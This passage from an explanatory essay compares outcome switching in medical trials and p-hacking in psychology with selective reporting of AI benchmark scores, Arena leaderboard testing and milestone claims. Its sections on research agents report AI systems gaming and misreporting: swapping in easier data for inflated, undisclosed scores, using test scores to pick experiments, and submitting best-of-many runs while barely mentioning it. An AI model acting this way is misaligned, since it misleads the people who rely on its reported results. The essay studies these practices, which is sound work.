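The disagreement was milder than that range suggests, since 22 of the 29 estimates lay between 1.1 and 1.5. The highest estimate had a 95% interval from 0.11 to 78.66, which is consistent with a large effect in either direction. The question was also ambiguous. It could mean whether players with dark skin get more red cards overall, or whether they get more than otherwise similar players in the same position, and the correct answers may differ.

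Because the data were identical, the variation must have come from the analysts. But the teams had little reason to prefer a significant result, so Silberzahn and colleagues distinguish this variation from p-hacking. They also point out that preregistration, a time-stamped record of the planned analysis made before the results are known, would not have prevented it, because the 29 teams could have registered different plans.

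### How often trials change their outcomes

Outcome switching is a common form of selective reporting in medical trials. A trial's protocol names a primary outcome, the main measure intended for judging whether the treatment works. The published article may then demote that outcome, drop it or replace it with another.

*Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials* (Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2004) compared the published articles from 102 trials with the protocols that two Danish ethics committees had approved in 1994 and 1995. Of the 82 trials whose protocol or article named a primary outcome, 51 (62%) changed, added or dropped at least one between protocol and publication, and none of their articles mentioned an amendment.

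Of the 51 trials, 16 had made changes that favoured significant results, 14 had made changes that favoured nonsignificant ones, and 11 had done some of each. Chan and colleagues could not tell for the other ten. These counts don't support reading 62% as the share of trials that made their results look better than they were. Some of the changes away from significance may also have been self-serving, for example if the significant result favoured the rival treatment, but the split is weak evidence of bias.

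The stronger evidence comes from comparing outcomes within each trial. In the 50 trials where Chan and colleagues could do this for measures of benefit, the odds of an outcome being fully reported were 2.4 times as high if it was significant. For example, fully reporting 71% of significant outcomes and 50% of the rest would produce that ratio. The median trial had 27 outcomes. If a treatment did nothing and its 27 outcomes were independent, there would be a 75% chance of at least one significant result and about a 50% chance of at least one in the treatment's favour. Real outcomes overlap, so the true chances are lower.

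Chan and colleagues also asked the researchers whether they had left out any outcomes. Of the 49 who replied, 42 said no, although the documents showed that all 42 had.

Nearly all of those trials had appeared in specialist journals. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked the 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They found that 58 (87%) broke reporting guidelines that all five journals had endorsed. That figure includes trials whose only fault was a missing or undeclared secondary outcome. Thirteen trials (19%) failed to report a primary outcome at all.

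The guidelines allow changes as long as researchers declare them. Goldacre and colleagues declared the two outcomes they added to their own project, but the trial researchers declared only 13.7% of the outcomes they had added. The average article contained 5.4 undeclared new outcomes.

Goldacre and colleagues sent the journals a correction letter about each of the 58 trials, and the journals published 23. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. Yet trials in the *New England Journal* correctly reported 96% of primary outcomes, the highest share among the five journals, so whether a journal published the letters was a poor guide to how much misreporting it had to correct.

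These audits show how common undisclosed changes are, but not why people made them. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of 27 earlier studies, in which the typical study found discrepancies in primary outcomes in 31% of trials. Eight of the studies looked at whether switching favoured significant results, and it did in half the trials. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often could not see all the outcomes a trial had measured.

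### Results before and after registration

If switching outcomes makes treatments look better, requiring researchers to name their outcomes publicly in advance should produce fewer positive results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, 2 (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, and none of the earlier ones, on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publication.

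Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to call that measure the primary outcome, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) would have counted as successes, about the same share as before 2000.

This before-and-after comparison is suggestive, but the whole group went from unregistered to registered at the same point, so anything else that changed in cardiology around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin make a good case against some alternative explanations. For example, about 60% of trials used a placebo in both periods, so later trials were no more likely to compare a drug with an effective rival. They also mention that approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, which is harder to dismiss.

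Their tables suggest that a change in primary outcomes may also explain part of the drop. Before 2000, 16 of the 30 trials had a primary outcome such as blood pressure, weight or artery width, which is usually easier to improve than survival. Only 4 of the 25 later trials did, and the rest counted events such as heart attacks and deaths. But most of the drop remains among the trials that counted events, of which 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

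Eighteen of the 25 registered trials had received their first funding before 2000, so registration came too late to affect their design and could only limit what investigators reported. This fits the idea that selective reporting had inflated the earlier results, but it also means that a trial's registered outcome may not have been its original one.

More recent trials also show how hard it is to isolate the effect of registration. *A Bayesian reevaluation of randomized controlled trials in assisted reproductive technology* (2026) covers 35 fertility trials published in four leading medical journals since 2010. Twenty-five of them (71%) found no significant effect on the primary outcome. That share rose from 60% in 2010–2015 to 75% in 2021–2025. It would be rash to attribute the rise to any one rule, because the first figure rests on just five trials and the share of trials with at least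 700 participants also rose, from 20% to 83%.

Psychology has a stricter form of commitment, the registered report. The journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results, so a study doesn't need a positive finding to be published. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) examined the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported it in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

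Researchers choose which format to use, and they may well use registered reports more often for risky ideas or to repeat findings they doubt. That could explain some of the difference between the two groups of papers. Still, 96% is hard to believe on its own. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, the studies would have needed a 96% chance of detecting a real effect, which is higher than most researchers aim for.

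Registration also seems to achieve little when the plan is vague. Brodeur and colleagues (2024) found that in randomized trials in economics, registration alone did little to reduce p-hacking, while detailed analysis plans did more. That makes sense, because a researcher who registers only a topic and a rough outcome can still choose among many analyses. But the detailed plans were not randomly assigned, and researchers who write them may be more careful in other ways too.

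### Where the comparison with AI holds

Outcome switching closely resembles category switching in AI. A company that tests a new model in many categories can lead its announcement with the best result, much as researchers can promote a trial's best outcome. Suppose five companies have equally good models and there are ten independent categories. Each company then has an 89% chance of coming first in at least one (1 − 0.8^10). Nearly all of them could truthfully claim to lead the world in some category, and readers who saw only one announcement would think that company was ahead.

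The main difference from AI is that outsiders can detect when a trial's outcomes were changed. Chan and colleagues could count the changes because an ethics committee had the protocols on file. AI companies seldom publish a plan saying which category will count, so no one can calculate an AI equivalent of the 62% figure. Asking the companies may not help much either, since 42 of 49 medical researchers wrongly denied leaving out any outcomes.

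The problem of forking paths also applies to AI milestone claims. A company might try only one difficult problem, in biology, and truthfully say that it did not pick the best of a hundred. But if the model had looked more promising in chemistry, the company would have tried a chemistry problem and the headline would have been about chemistry. The tasks that could have supported a milestone claim therefore include problems that nobody attempted, and a complete list of attempts would not reveal them.

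When a company tries many tasks, the failures it doesn't report resemble the unpublished experiments that Simmons and colleagues admitted their rules would miss. The company can describe its prompts, harness and scoring in full in a paper and still leave out 99 problems on which the same set-up failed.

### Where it breaks down

False positives are a poor analogy for AI milestones. If someone repeats the Beatles experiment with a proper plan, the effect should disappear, because songs don't change people's ages. But a mathematical problem that an AI system has correctly solved stays solved, and readers are mistaken only if they conclude that the system can solve other problems like it.

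A closer medical parallel is a treatment that improves a measurement without giving patients the benefit they want. SANDS, one of the two positive trials after 2000 in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, found an improvement in the thickness of the carotid artery wall but no difference in deaths or cardiovascular events. CAST, an older trial in the sample, found that drugs used to suppress irregular heartbeats increased deaths. The drugs did have the effect on heartbeat that their makers claimed, just as GPT-4 did pass the bar exam.

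The 61% from the simulations is the chance of finding an effect where none exists, so it doesn't imply that most AI milestones are false. A system that has solved a problem plainly has some ability. But selection weakens the evidence in AI too, because a success that was likely whether the system was strong or weak is little evidence of which it is.

Effect sizes also differ. Gelman and Loken say that many possible comparisons would not be a huge problem if real differences and samples were large and measurement error was small. Their examples come from studies of small effects in small, noisy samples, whereas some AI gains are much larger. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, and picking the easiest projects can't explain that, because the index reports a rate over the whole set. But when two models are a couple of points apart on a combined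 index, the lessons from psychology apply fully.

Finally, a drug that doesn't work this year won't work next year either, whereas AI systems keep improving. In the simple model of task difficulty, a system that had just solved the easiest of 100 tasks could do most tasks of that kind three years later. If registration caused most of the fall from 57% to 8% in the heart trials, many of the earlier successes were probably never real. Making AI companies name their tasks in advance would also reduce successes at first, but AI systems would reach many of the missed milestones a few years later.

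## Controlled experiments on choosing benchmarks and submissions

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company chose a favourable task, because they don't know what else it could have chosen. Experimenters can avoid this problem by drawing up the options themselves. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, did this with two AI systems that carry out research projects from the first idea to the finished paper. Other researchers have entered their own models on a public leaderboard to see how much a company gains by submitting several models and publishing only the best one's score.

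### Four benchmarks out of twenty

Luo and colleagues invented a task so that it could not have appeared in either system's training data. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and the solver has to learn from examples which strings fit a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red". The researchers built 20 increasingly difficult benchmarks by adding parts to the rule, lengthening the strings or using more varied symbols. They gave the benchmarks random five-letter names, shuffled the list for every run and asked the system to pick four for testing its own method. In half of the runs, the list also gave a best earlier score for each benchmark, which the researchers had made up, with higher scores for the easier benchmarks.

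Sakana AI's AI Scientist v2 wrote 1,000 research plans with the earlier scores and 1,000 without. Only about a third named any benchmarks (350 with the scores and 308 without).

| Difficulty of the benchmark | Share of choices without earlier scores | Share of choices with earlier scores |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest fifth | 18.0% | 47.1% |
| Second | 17.9% | 16.4% |
| Third | 22.6% | 11.5% |
| Fourth | 18.2% | 9.0% |
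| Hardest fifth | 23.3% | 15.9% |

Without the scores, the choices were spread about evenly, as expected when the names are meaningless. With the scores, nearly half fell in the easiest fifth, a change far too large to be chance. Removing the scores also removed the instruction to compare results with them, so either the scores or the instruction must have caused the shift.

Agent Laboratory, the second system, chose benchmarks without regard to difficulty. It took the first four on the list in 82% of the runs in which it made a choice, and still did so in 80% without the scores. A random choice of four would match the first four about once in 4,845 tries. This did no harm here because Luo and colleagues had shuffled the list. Most real lists aren't shuffled, so whoever writes one for such a system may be choosing its tasks without realising it.

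### Why easy choices don't prove an intent to flatter

The experiment doesn't establish that The AI Scientist v2 chose benchmarks in order to get a good result, because the prompt asked it to justify its choice by how the benchmarks "align with your algorithm's strengths". A human researcher given that instruction might well pick favourable benchmarks too. Luo and colleagues don't report a version of the test without the phrase, so we can't tell how much of the effect it explains.

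The system also had no information about a benchmark except an earlier score, so any reason for choosing one had to come from that score. A high score may be a sign of an easy win or, equally, of a clean dataset that other researchers have used successfully.

Easy benchmarks aren't clearly the self-serving choice, because the prompt told the system to show improvements over the earlier scores, and if the best earlier method gets 95%, only five points are left to gain. The system also chose from the hardest fifth of benchmarks more often than from the next hardest fifth, which is odd if it was avoiding difficulty.

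A high average on mostly easy benchmarks misleads readers of the finished paper either way, because it is weak evidence of performance on the hard ones. But the remedy depends on the motive. If the prompt caused the problem, its author can fix it by rewriting a sentence.

### Substituted data, odd metrics and selected runs

The study's clearest case of task selection came from an experiment on whether the systems peeked at the test answers. Luo and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test items, so that an honest method could score only about 80% or 70%. They ran each system 20 times and found no peeking. In five runs, however, The AI Scientist v2 replaced the data with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself, and scored 80.3%, 97.5% and, three times, 100%. Agent Laboratory made similar substitutions in two runs. Neither of its two papers disclosed this, and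 The AI Scientist v2's papers sometimes didn't either, so readers would have thought the scores came from the original test.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate metric misuse. They offered the systems two equally sensible accuracy measures, one weighted towards strings with many different shapes and the other towards strings with many different colours. They then mislabelled test items so that one measure came out lower. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs in which the prompt listed it first, including the ten in which it gave the lower score. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs and used others instead. These choices look arbitrary rather than self-serving, but with ten runs per setting, the experiment could have missed a mild preference for the higher score.

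The results on selecting experiments are more worrying. The AI Scientist v2 and Agent Laboratory both run several experiments, then use an automatic reward step to pick the one to develop or report. Sound practice is to make that choice on separate validation data and use the test data once, at the end. Luo and colleagues took five finished experiments from each of 20 projects and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. After the reversal, the reward step in The AI Scientist v2 picked that experiment in 31.5% of trials, down from 82%, and picked the one with the worst validation results in 49%, up from zero. Agent Laboratory shifted in the same direction but less, from 78.5% to 43.5% for the best and from 1% to 10% for the worst.

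Only the test scores had changed, so the reward step must have been using them. It is less clear how much this inflates the results in an ordinary paper, because validation and test scores seldom disagree so much. With 10,000 test items, as in this experiment, and five equally good methods that are each 80% accurate, picking the one with the highest test score would add only about half a percentage point.

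Finally, Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model acting as a reviewer, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, could spot the four faults they had studied. Half of the projects it checked for each fault had that fault, in some cases because the researchers had planted it. The model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper, which is no better than guessing, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. That is a good reason to make authors submit both. But even with the logs and code, the model wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects. If one project in ten were faulty, fewer than a quarter of those it flagged would have the fault.

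### Newer research agents

These were 2025 systems, and The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, a small OpenAI model that is now far behind the best. Better models may no longer make the mistake of taking the first four items on a list. The problem with the reward step is more likely to persist because it comes partly from the harness, and a stronger model that sees the test scores before choosing can still use them to choose.

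Experiments with 2026 models suggest that selection remains common when the prompt encourages it. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 88%, compared with the 5% expected from a single planned test. In the simulation by Simmons and colleagues, a psychologist with all four choices left open found a significant result 61% of the time.

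The same researchers also reran agents on subsamples of real data to test whether they were more likely to choose an analysis when its result looked good. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to choose an analysis when its result looked good, whereas Claude Sonnet 5.5 used the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, yet it chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. An agent's statement that it has been careful is therefore weak evidence that it has been.

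The wording of a prompt can change an agent's conclusions. In *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026), one agent concluded that the data supported the hypothesis in 2 of 20 runs with a neutral prompt and in 18 of 20 with a prompt that pushed it to confirm. With the second prompt, it planned less explicitly, and the number of conclusions that quoted a rule fixed in advance fell from ten to two, though it didn't loosen its stated criteria. Because anyone can rerun a released model until it gives the desired answer, *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes registering an analysis for a model that isn't out yet.

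Selective reporting also occurs in machine-learning research by agents. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani et al., 2026) describes a case study, InnovationEval, in which agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned this only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts show they were aware of it. Little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection that went beyond the task's rules.

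Agents' choices can also make AI look less capable than it is. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents six days to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and presented weak negative results as substantial findings. Someone who judged AI by the agents' work might well underestimate it, though two projects are too few to show whether agents err more often in this direction or the flattering one.

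### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Companies can select among versions of a model as well as among tasks. Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena, ranks models by public vote. A user types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into scores on a scale like the one used to rate chess players. A model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead wins just over 51% of the time.

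*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies entered several unreleased versions of a model on a leaderboard under code names. A company could see how each version scored and publish only the one it preferred. The researchers counted 27 private versions from Meta between January and March 2025, in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and 10 from Google. A separate leaderboard for models that handle images had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic laboratories.

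Singh and colleagues identified the anonymous models' owners by asking the models who had made them, and they concede that this may have led to some mistakes. The abstract of the later conference version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* attributes the 27 only to "one provider". Meta's private testing is not in dispute, though. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, the operators confirmed that they had helped the company with pre-release testing for Llama 4, as they had helped many others.

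The researchers couldn't see the private versions' scores, so they didn't directly observe any company publishing only its best-scoring version. They showed that companies had the opportunity to do this, then tried to measure how much companies could gain from it. Many of the researchers work at Cohere, as they disclose, and Cohere's models compete on the same leaderboard.

### A lucky score or a better model

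Singh and colleagues first simulated a company that tests several versions of a model, with an average score of 1200, and publishes the highest scorer. They say in one passage that picking the best of 10 versions raises the published score by about 100 points, and in another that picking the best of 20 raises it by about 50. The bell-curve calculation used for lucky test scores implies a standard deviation of 65 points among the versions' scores in the first case and 27 in the second.

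LMArena, the company behind the site, made much the same objection. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, it argues that the simulated gain depends entirely on a spread that Singh and colleagues chose arbitrarily. In LMArena's own simulation, testing 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of about 11 points. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original simulation doesn't separate choosing a better version from choosing one that was just lucky. LMArena sees nothing wrong with choosing a better version, since it considers helping companies find their best model part of a benchmark's job.

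In one real test, Singh and colleagues entered the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. As LMArena points out, the margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a gap of this size is expected by chance. But this also means that chance can move a model past four others. At that level of precision, a company that entered 27 identical copies could expect the best to score about 20 points too high. Based on LMArena's simulation, the gain would be closer to 10 points if each copy received 3,000 votes.

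The researchers then entered two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. They scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them. The 38-point gap is slightly more than twice its standard error, so it probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked, though luck may have contributed.

LMArena is right that publishing the better of two versions isn't cheating, provided that customers get that version, but the practice makes comparisons between companies unreliable. If one company enters 27 versions and another enters one, the first can rank higher even when its models are slightly worse on average.

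Voters' preferences may also have little to do with general ability. When Singh and colleagues trained a small model on a mix containing 70% Arena data, it won 49.9% of comparisons with a rival on a set of Arena prompts, up from 23.5% with no such data. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. LMArena fairly objects that an AI judge decided those comparisons, so the gain on the real leaderboard could be smaller.

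*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, reports that runs of the same agent on the same task produced different scores, and that the highest scores came disproportionately from runs that had not followed the instructions. A company that keeps only its highest-scoring runs would therefore be likely to keep some of these.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta entered a conversation-tuned version of its new Llama 4 Maverick on the LMArena leaderboard, which was not the version it released to the public. The entry went straight to second place, behind only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. People who downloaded the released model noticed that it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled answers they had seen in the Arena.

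Meta had labelled that version "experimental", and the rules did not specifically forbid customised models. But according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the score did not apply to the model people could download, and Meta didn't mention this. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. LMArena then tested the released version. Wiggers reports in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models* that it ranked below three older models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

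The customised version may have deserved its votes, but it was a mistake to treat them as evidence about another model. Meta may have done something similar elsewhere. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. If so, each score could be accurate even though no single model could achieve them all.

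### What the new rules fix

Arena has since changed its rules, and the current ones would probably have caught the Maverick problem. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, updated in April 2026, a company that wants a model listed before its release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. If Arena first tested a model anonymously, it also marks the score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the model after release.

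Collecting fresh votes is a good way to correct for luck, because a version that won by chance has no advantage in the next round. But companies still benefit from having had many versions to choose from. They are still allowed to test several, receive the results privately and withdraw the ones they don't want. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit the number of private versions, perhaps to three at a time. Without such a rule, the leaderboard still doesn't show how many versions each company tested.

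Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can similarly submit many AI-written papers to conferences and announce only the acceptances. Sakana AI was more transparent when it tested The AI Scientist v2, reporting that it had entered three papers for a workshop and that one had scored above the acceptance threshold.

Controlled experiments can establish that a mechanism works. When Luo and colleagues changed only the test scores, the reward step picked different experiments. But such studies can't show how often companies' announcements depend on these choices, because the experimenters set up the options and companies keep their own options private. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reports more than 300 pre-release tests alongside more than 400 public models, so private testing was clearly routine, though some of those tests may have been ordinary quality checks. LMArena could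 show how much selection occurred on its leaderboard by publishing, for each released model, how many versions its developer had tested and where the released one ranked among them.

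## Audits of published benchmark scores

Researchers have collected companies' published scores in bulk and looked for the patterns that selection would produce, to find out how much it has inflated the scores.

### One scale for 38 benchmarks

If companies report the benchmarks that flatter their models, the models should look better on those benchmarks than on others. Raw scores can't settle this, because 40% on a hard benchmark may be more impressive than 90% on an easy one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around the problem by estimating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. They assume that

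score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The slope α depends on how much the benchmark's questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is high, and scores shoot up from near zero to near 100% once models reach that level.

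Only differences between C and D matter, so the scale needs a reference point. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2.65 and a slope of 3, the formula would predict a score of 50% for GPT-5 and 4% for GPT-4.

The fit uses 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models' scores link the tests they took. The best models improved by 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), the growth rate used earlier in the simple model of task difficulty.

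A single capability score is a simplification. Claude models tended to beat their predicted scores on SWE-bench Verified and fall short on GeoBench, which involves images, while some of Google's Gemini models did the reverse. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of much the same data in which the most important dimension after general capability was "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and maths.

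### Testing for gaming

To look for gaming or selective reporting, Ho and colleagues compared two groups of benchmarks. They called a benchmark "optimized-for" if any of eight AI labs had publicly reported a score on it. They kept only benchmarks from 2024 or later, so that the groups would be of similar difficulty, and compared nine optimized-for benchmarks with ten others. They then estimated every model's capability separately on each group. To keep the scales aligned, they placed one benchmark in both groups, and they repeated the estimates with different shared benchmarks.

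On average, capability came out 0.12 units higher on the optimized-for benchmarks. At 0.55 units a year, that is about a fifth of a year's progress, or two and a half months. The paper's figure is a sixth of a year, which would fit its estimate of faster growth after April 2024, 0.69 units a year.

The gap could easily be due to chance. When the researchers split the benchmarks at random instead, they often got gaps as large. The p-values averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the shared benchmark.

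This is good evidence against the idea that gaming explains most of the progress on benchmarks, but the test could have missed a moderate effect. If the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that only a gap of at least 0.19 units, or about four months of progress, would have been significant. The true effect would have had to be about six months of progress for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

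The top ten models in the study were within about 0.2 units of each other, and GPT-5 was only 0.14 ahead of OpenAI's earlier o3. A company that gained even 0.12 units from gaming could therefore move up several places if its rivals gained nothing.

The definition of "optimized-for" is also very loose. Once a single lab has reported a benchmark, it goes in that group for every model, including models whose developers never mentioned it. This dilutes the effect of any real gaming and can completely hide the practice most like outcome switching in medicine. Suppose one company reports only coding, where its models are strongest, and another reports only maths for the same reason. Both benchmarks count as optimized-for, so each model's strong and weak subjects average out within the group. The test would find nothing, even though each company had reported only its best subject.

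The choice of data also limits the test. Many of the scores come from evaluations run by Epoch AI or other outsiders, and Ho and colleagues excluded agents built specially for SWE-bench Verified because these might overstate a model's general ability. The test can therefore detect models that developers have tuned to a benchmark, but is less suited to detecting flattering scores in company announcements.

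A real gap could also be innocent, because labs presumably report benchmarks for the skills they work on, and their models may well be better at those skills. Finally, the test can't be used to assess one-off milestone claims such as "AI solves open problem", because they aren't benchmark percentages and so aren't in the database.

### A steady trend and shifting ranks

The choice of benchmarks hardly affected the estimated speed of progress. Ho and colleagues refitted the model 100 times, each time dropping some of the benchmarks at random. The median growth rate was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with all the benchmarks, and 95% of the results lay between 0.43 and 0.64. The starting date made more difference, as including the sparse data from before 2023 lowered the rate to 0.42.

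Random subsets can't reveal a bias that all the benchmarks share. Ho and colleagues say their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and most subsets of it will lean the same way. If AI is improving more slowly at, say, dealing with clients, none of the 100 runs would show it.

Rankings of models depend much more on the choice of tasks than the trend does. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) used existing scores for 55 language models on SuperGLUE, then a standard set of eight language tasks, and ranked the models on each of the 70 possible combinations of four tasks. Six different models came first on at least one combination, and there were almost 60 different versions of the top three. Someone could therefore choose tasks to make a particular model win, but only if it was one of those six.

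Those models are now old, but rankings still depend on the choice of tasks. *fNIRSAtlas* (2026) compared ten models that classify brain signals on 22 tasks. Rankings based on five random tasks usually resembled the full ranking, with a median correlation of 0.92, but the correlation could be as low as 0.67. Typically only 2 of the 45 pairs of models differed significantly on five tasks, compared with 15 on all 22, so many of the changes in rank were probably among models too close to separate. Adding tasks doesn't always help, though. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that agent benchmarks differ sharply in how clearly they rank models as the number of tasks grows.

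The trend can be steady while the rankings shift because the gaps between leading models are small compared with several years of progress. A change of benchmarks that moves a model by 0.1 units can reorder the top ten, but 0.1 units is only about two months of growth. Choosing a different reasonable set of benchmarks would therefore often overturn a claim that one model is the best in the world, but almost never the claim that AI has improved enormously since 2023.

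### Who reported each score

Readers could spot selective reporting more easily if several organizations published scores for the same model on the same benchmark, but this rarely happens. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. Of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a score from only one party.

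That party usually isn't the developer, because the collection draws heavily on public leaderboards and other outside testing. The developer was the only source of scores for 15.1% of combinations on agent benchmarks, 12.5% on general ones and 0.8% on safety ones. Independent results are scarcest for agent benchmarks, but they would be most useful there because a change of harness can move a score by ten points or more.

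When several organizations did report a score, they often disagreed. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organization had scored a model by the same metric, and in 94 of them (52%) the scores differed by more than their 5% threshold. They also give a rate of 7.2% for all combinations with more than one reporting party, but the 52% is probably the better guide to how often like-for-like scores differ.

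The 181 cases aren't a random sample, because organizations tend to test the same model only when the model and the benchmark are popular. The threshold also doesn't account for chance, which can produce gaps of this size on a small test such as GPQA-Diamond. For both reasons, the result doesn't show that half of all published scores are unreliable.

Disagreements between scores usually cannot be explained because the test settings are missing. For 96.5% of results, the published record lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of the model's answer. For the 180 combinations that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers had filled in none of these details and outsiders had filled in 17%.

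Reuel and colleagues propose to replace the usual "model X scored Y on Z" with a record that has five levels:

| Level | What it identifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Family | A group of related benchmarks | MATH |
| Composite | A collection that presents several benchmarks together, if there is one | Artificial Analysis |
| Benchmark | One dataset with its scoring method | MATH-500 |
| Split | A part of the benchmark | Advanced maths |
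| Metric | The scoring rule | Accuracy |

"GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" sounds like a result for the whole benchmark family, but it refers to accuracy on one part of one benchmark. A company that wants a high score can choose the benchmark, the part and the metric, and the record shows which ones it chose.

The record seldom shows what results other choices would have given. The 49,865 combinations contain only 50,461 separate results at the most detailed level, barely more than one each. If a company reports its best split and nobody has reported the others, the record will be accurate, but readers won't know whether that split was typical. Readers also couldn't check what the company had planned to report, because the field for a preregistration link was empty for every benchmark.

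### Papers that test outdated models

Academic research has a bias in the opposite direction. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers, most of them from 2023 to early 2026, that tested language models on practical tasks in areas such as medicine, law and education. It used the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare the best model each paper tested with the best model available to the public at the time of the test. Among the 12,668 papers it could score, the median gap was 10.45 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is about 8 points behind GPT-5 on the same index and 0.43 units behind it on the scale of Ho and colleagues, so the median gap is very roughly a year of progress.

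The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when they ran their tests. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed the tests were run 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a full year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 papers they could score that gave a test date, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about four months of progress by the same rough conversion. These papers may not be typical, since medical papers state the date far more often than coding papers do. In all of these analyses, the median paper tested a model that was already behind, and the gap grew over time, by about 4 points a year in the main analysis.

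Testing an old model would do little harm if papers clearly limited their conclusions to that model, but Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A test of GPT-4o mini without web search can become "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis", an example they made up to avoid singling out a real paper. As in a milestone claim, the conclusion is broader than the evidence, but here it makes AI look less capable than it is.

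It doesn't look as if sceptics are deliberately choosing weak models. If they were, papers with negative conclusions should have larger gaps than papers with positive ones. The gaps in the negative papers were 0.29 points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance (95% interval 0.79 smaller to 0.20 larger). Cost, limited access and slow publication are more plausible explanations, though the study didn't test them.

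The study also doesn't show how many conclusions would change with a newer model, though some of the failures would probably persist. A reader who takes "AI can't do X" from a 2026 paper should at least check which model failed. In about 5% of that year's papers, the best model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or older. That figure is partly a guess, because most of those papers identified the model only as "ChatGPT".

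### Progress on tasks fixed in advance

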